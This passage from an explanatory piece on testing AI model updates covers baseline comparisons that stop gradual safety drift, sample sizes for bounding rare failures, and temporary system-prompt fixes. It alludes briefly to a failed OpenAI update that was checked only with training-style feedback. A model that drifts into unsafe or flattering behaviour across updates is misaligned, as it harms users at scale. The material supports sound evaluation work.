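The first check requires some new human work, because a developer has to find out which old comparisons people still agree with. The second check should not rely only on the kind of feedback used in training, because OpenAI's A/B test did so and failed.

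For every check, the developer should compare the new version with a fixed older version as well as with its immediate predecessor. If each monthly update is allowed to lose up to one point on a safety test, the model could lose twelve points in a year without any single update failing.

Safety limits take the most testing because failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. That is a lot to review when each attempt is a long conversation that a person has to read. A model that passes the smaller test could still cause harm at ChatGPT's scale. If 1% of 500 million weekly users each raised a sensitive subject once a week, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 5,000 failures a week.

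Waiting is more harmful when preferences change suddenly. In that case, a developer can change the system prompt first, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night, and test the retrained model while the new prompt is in use. The new prompt also needs some testing.
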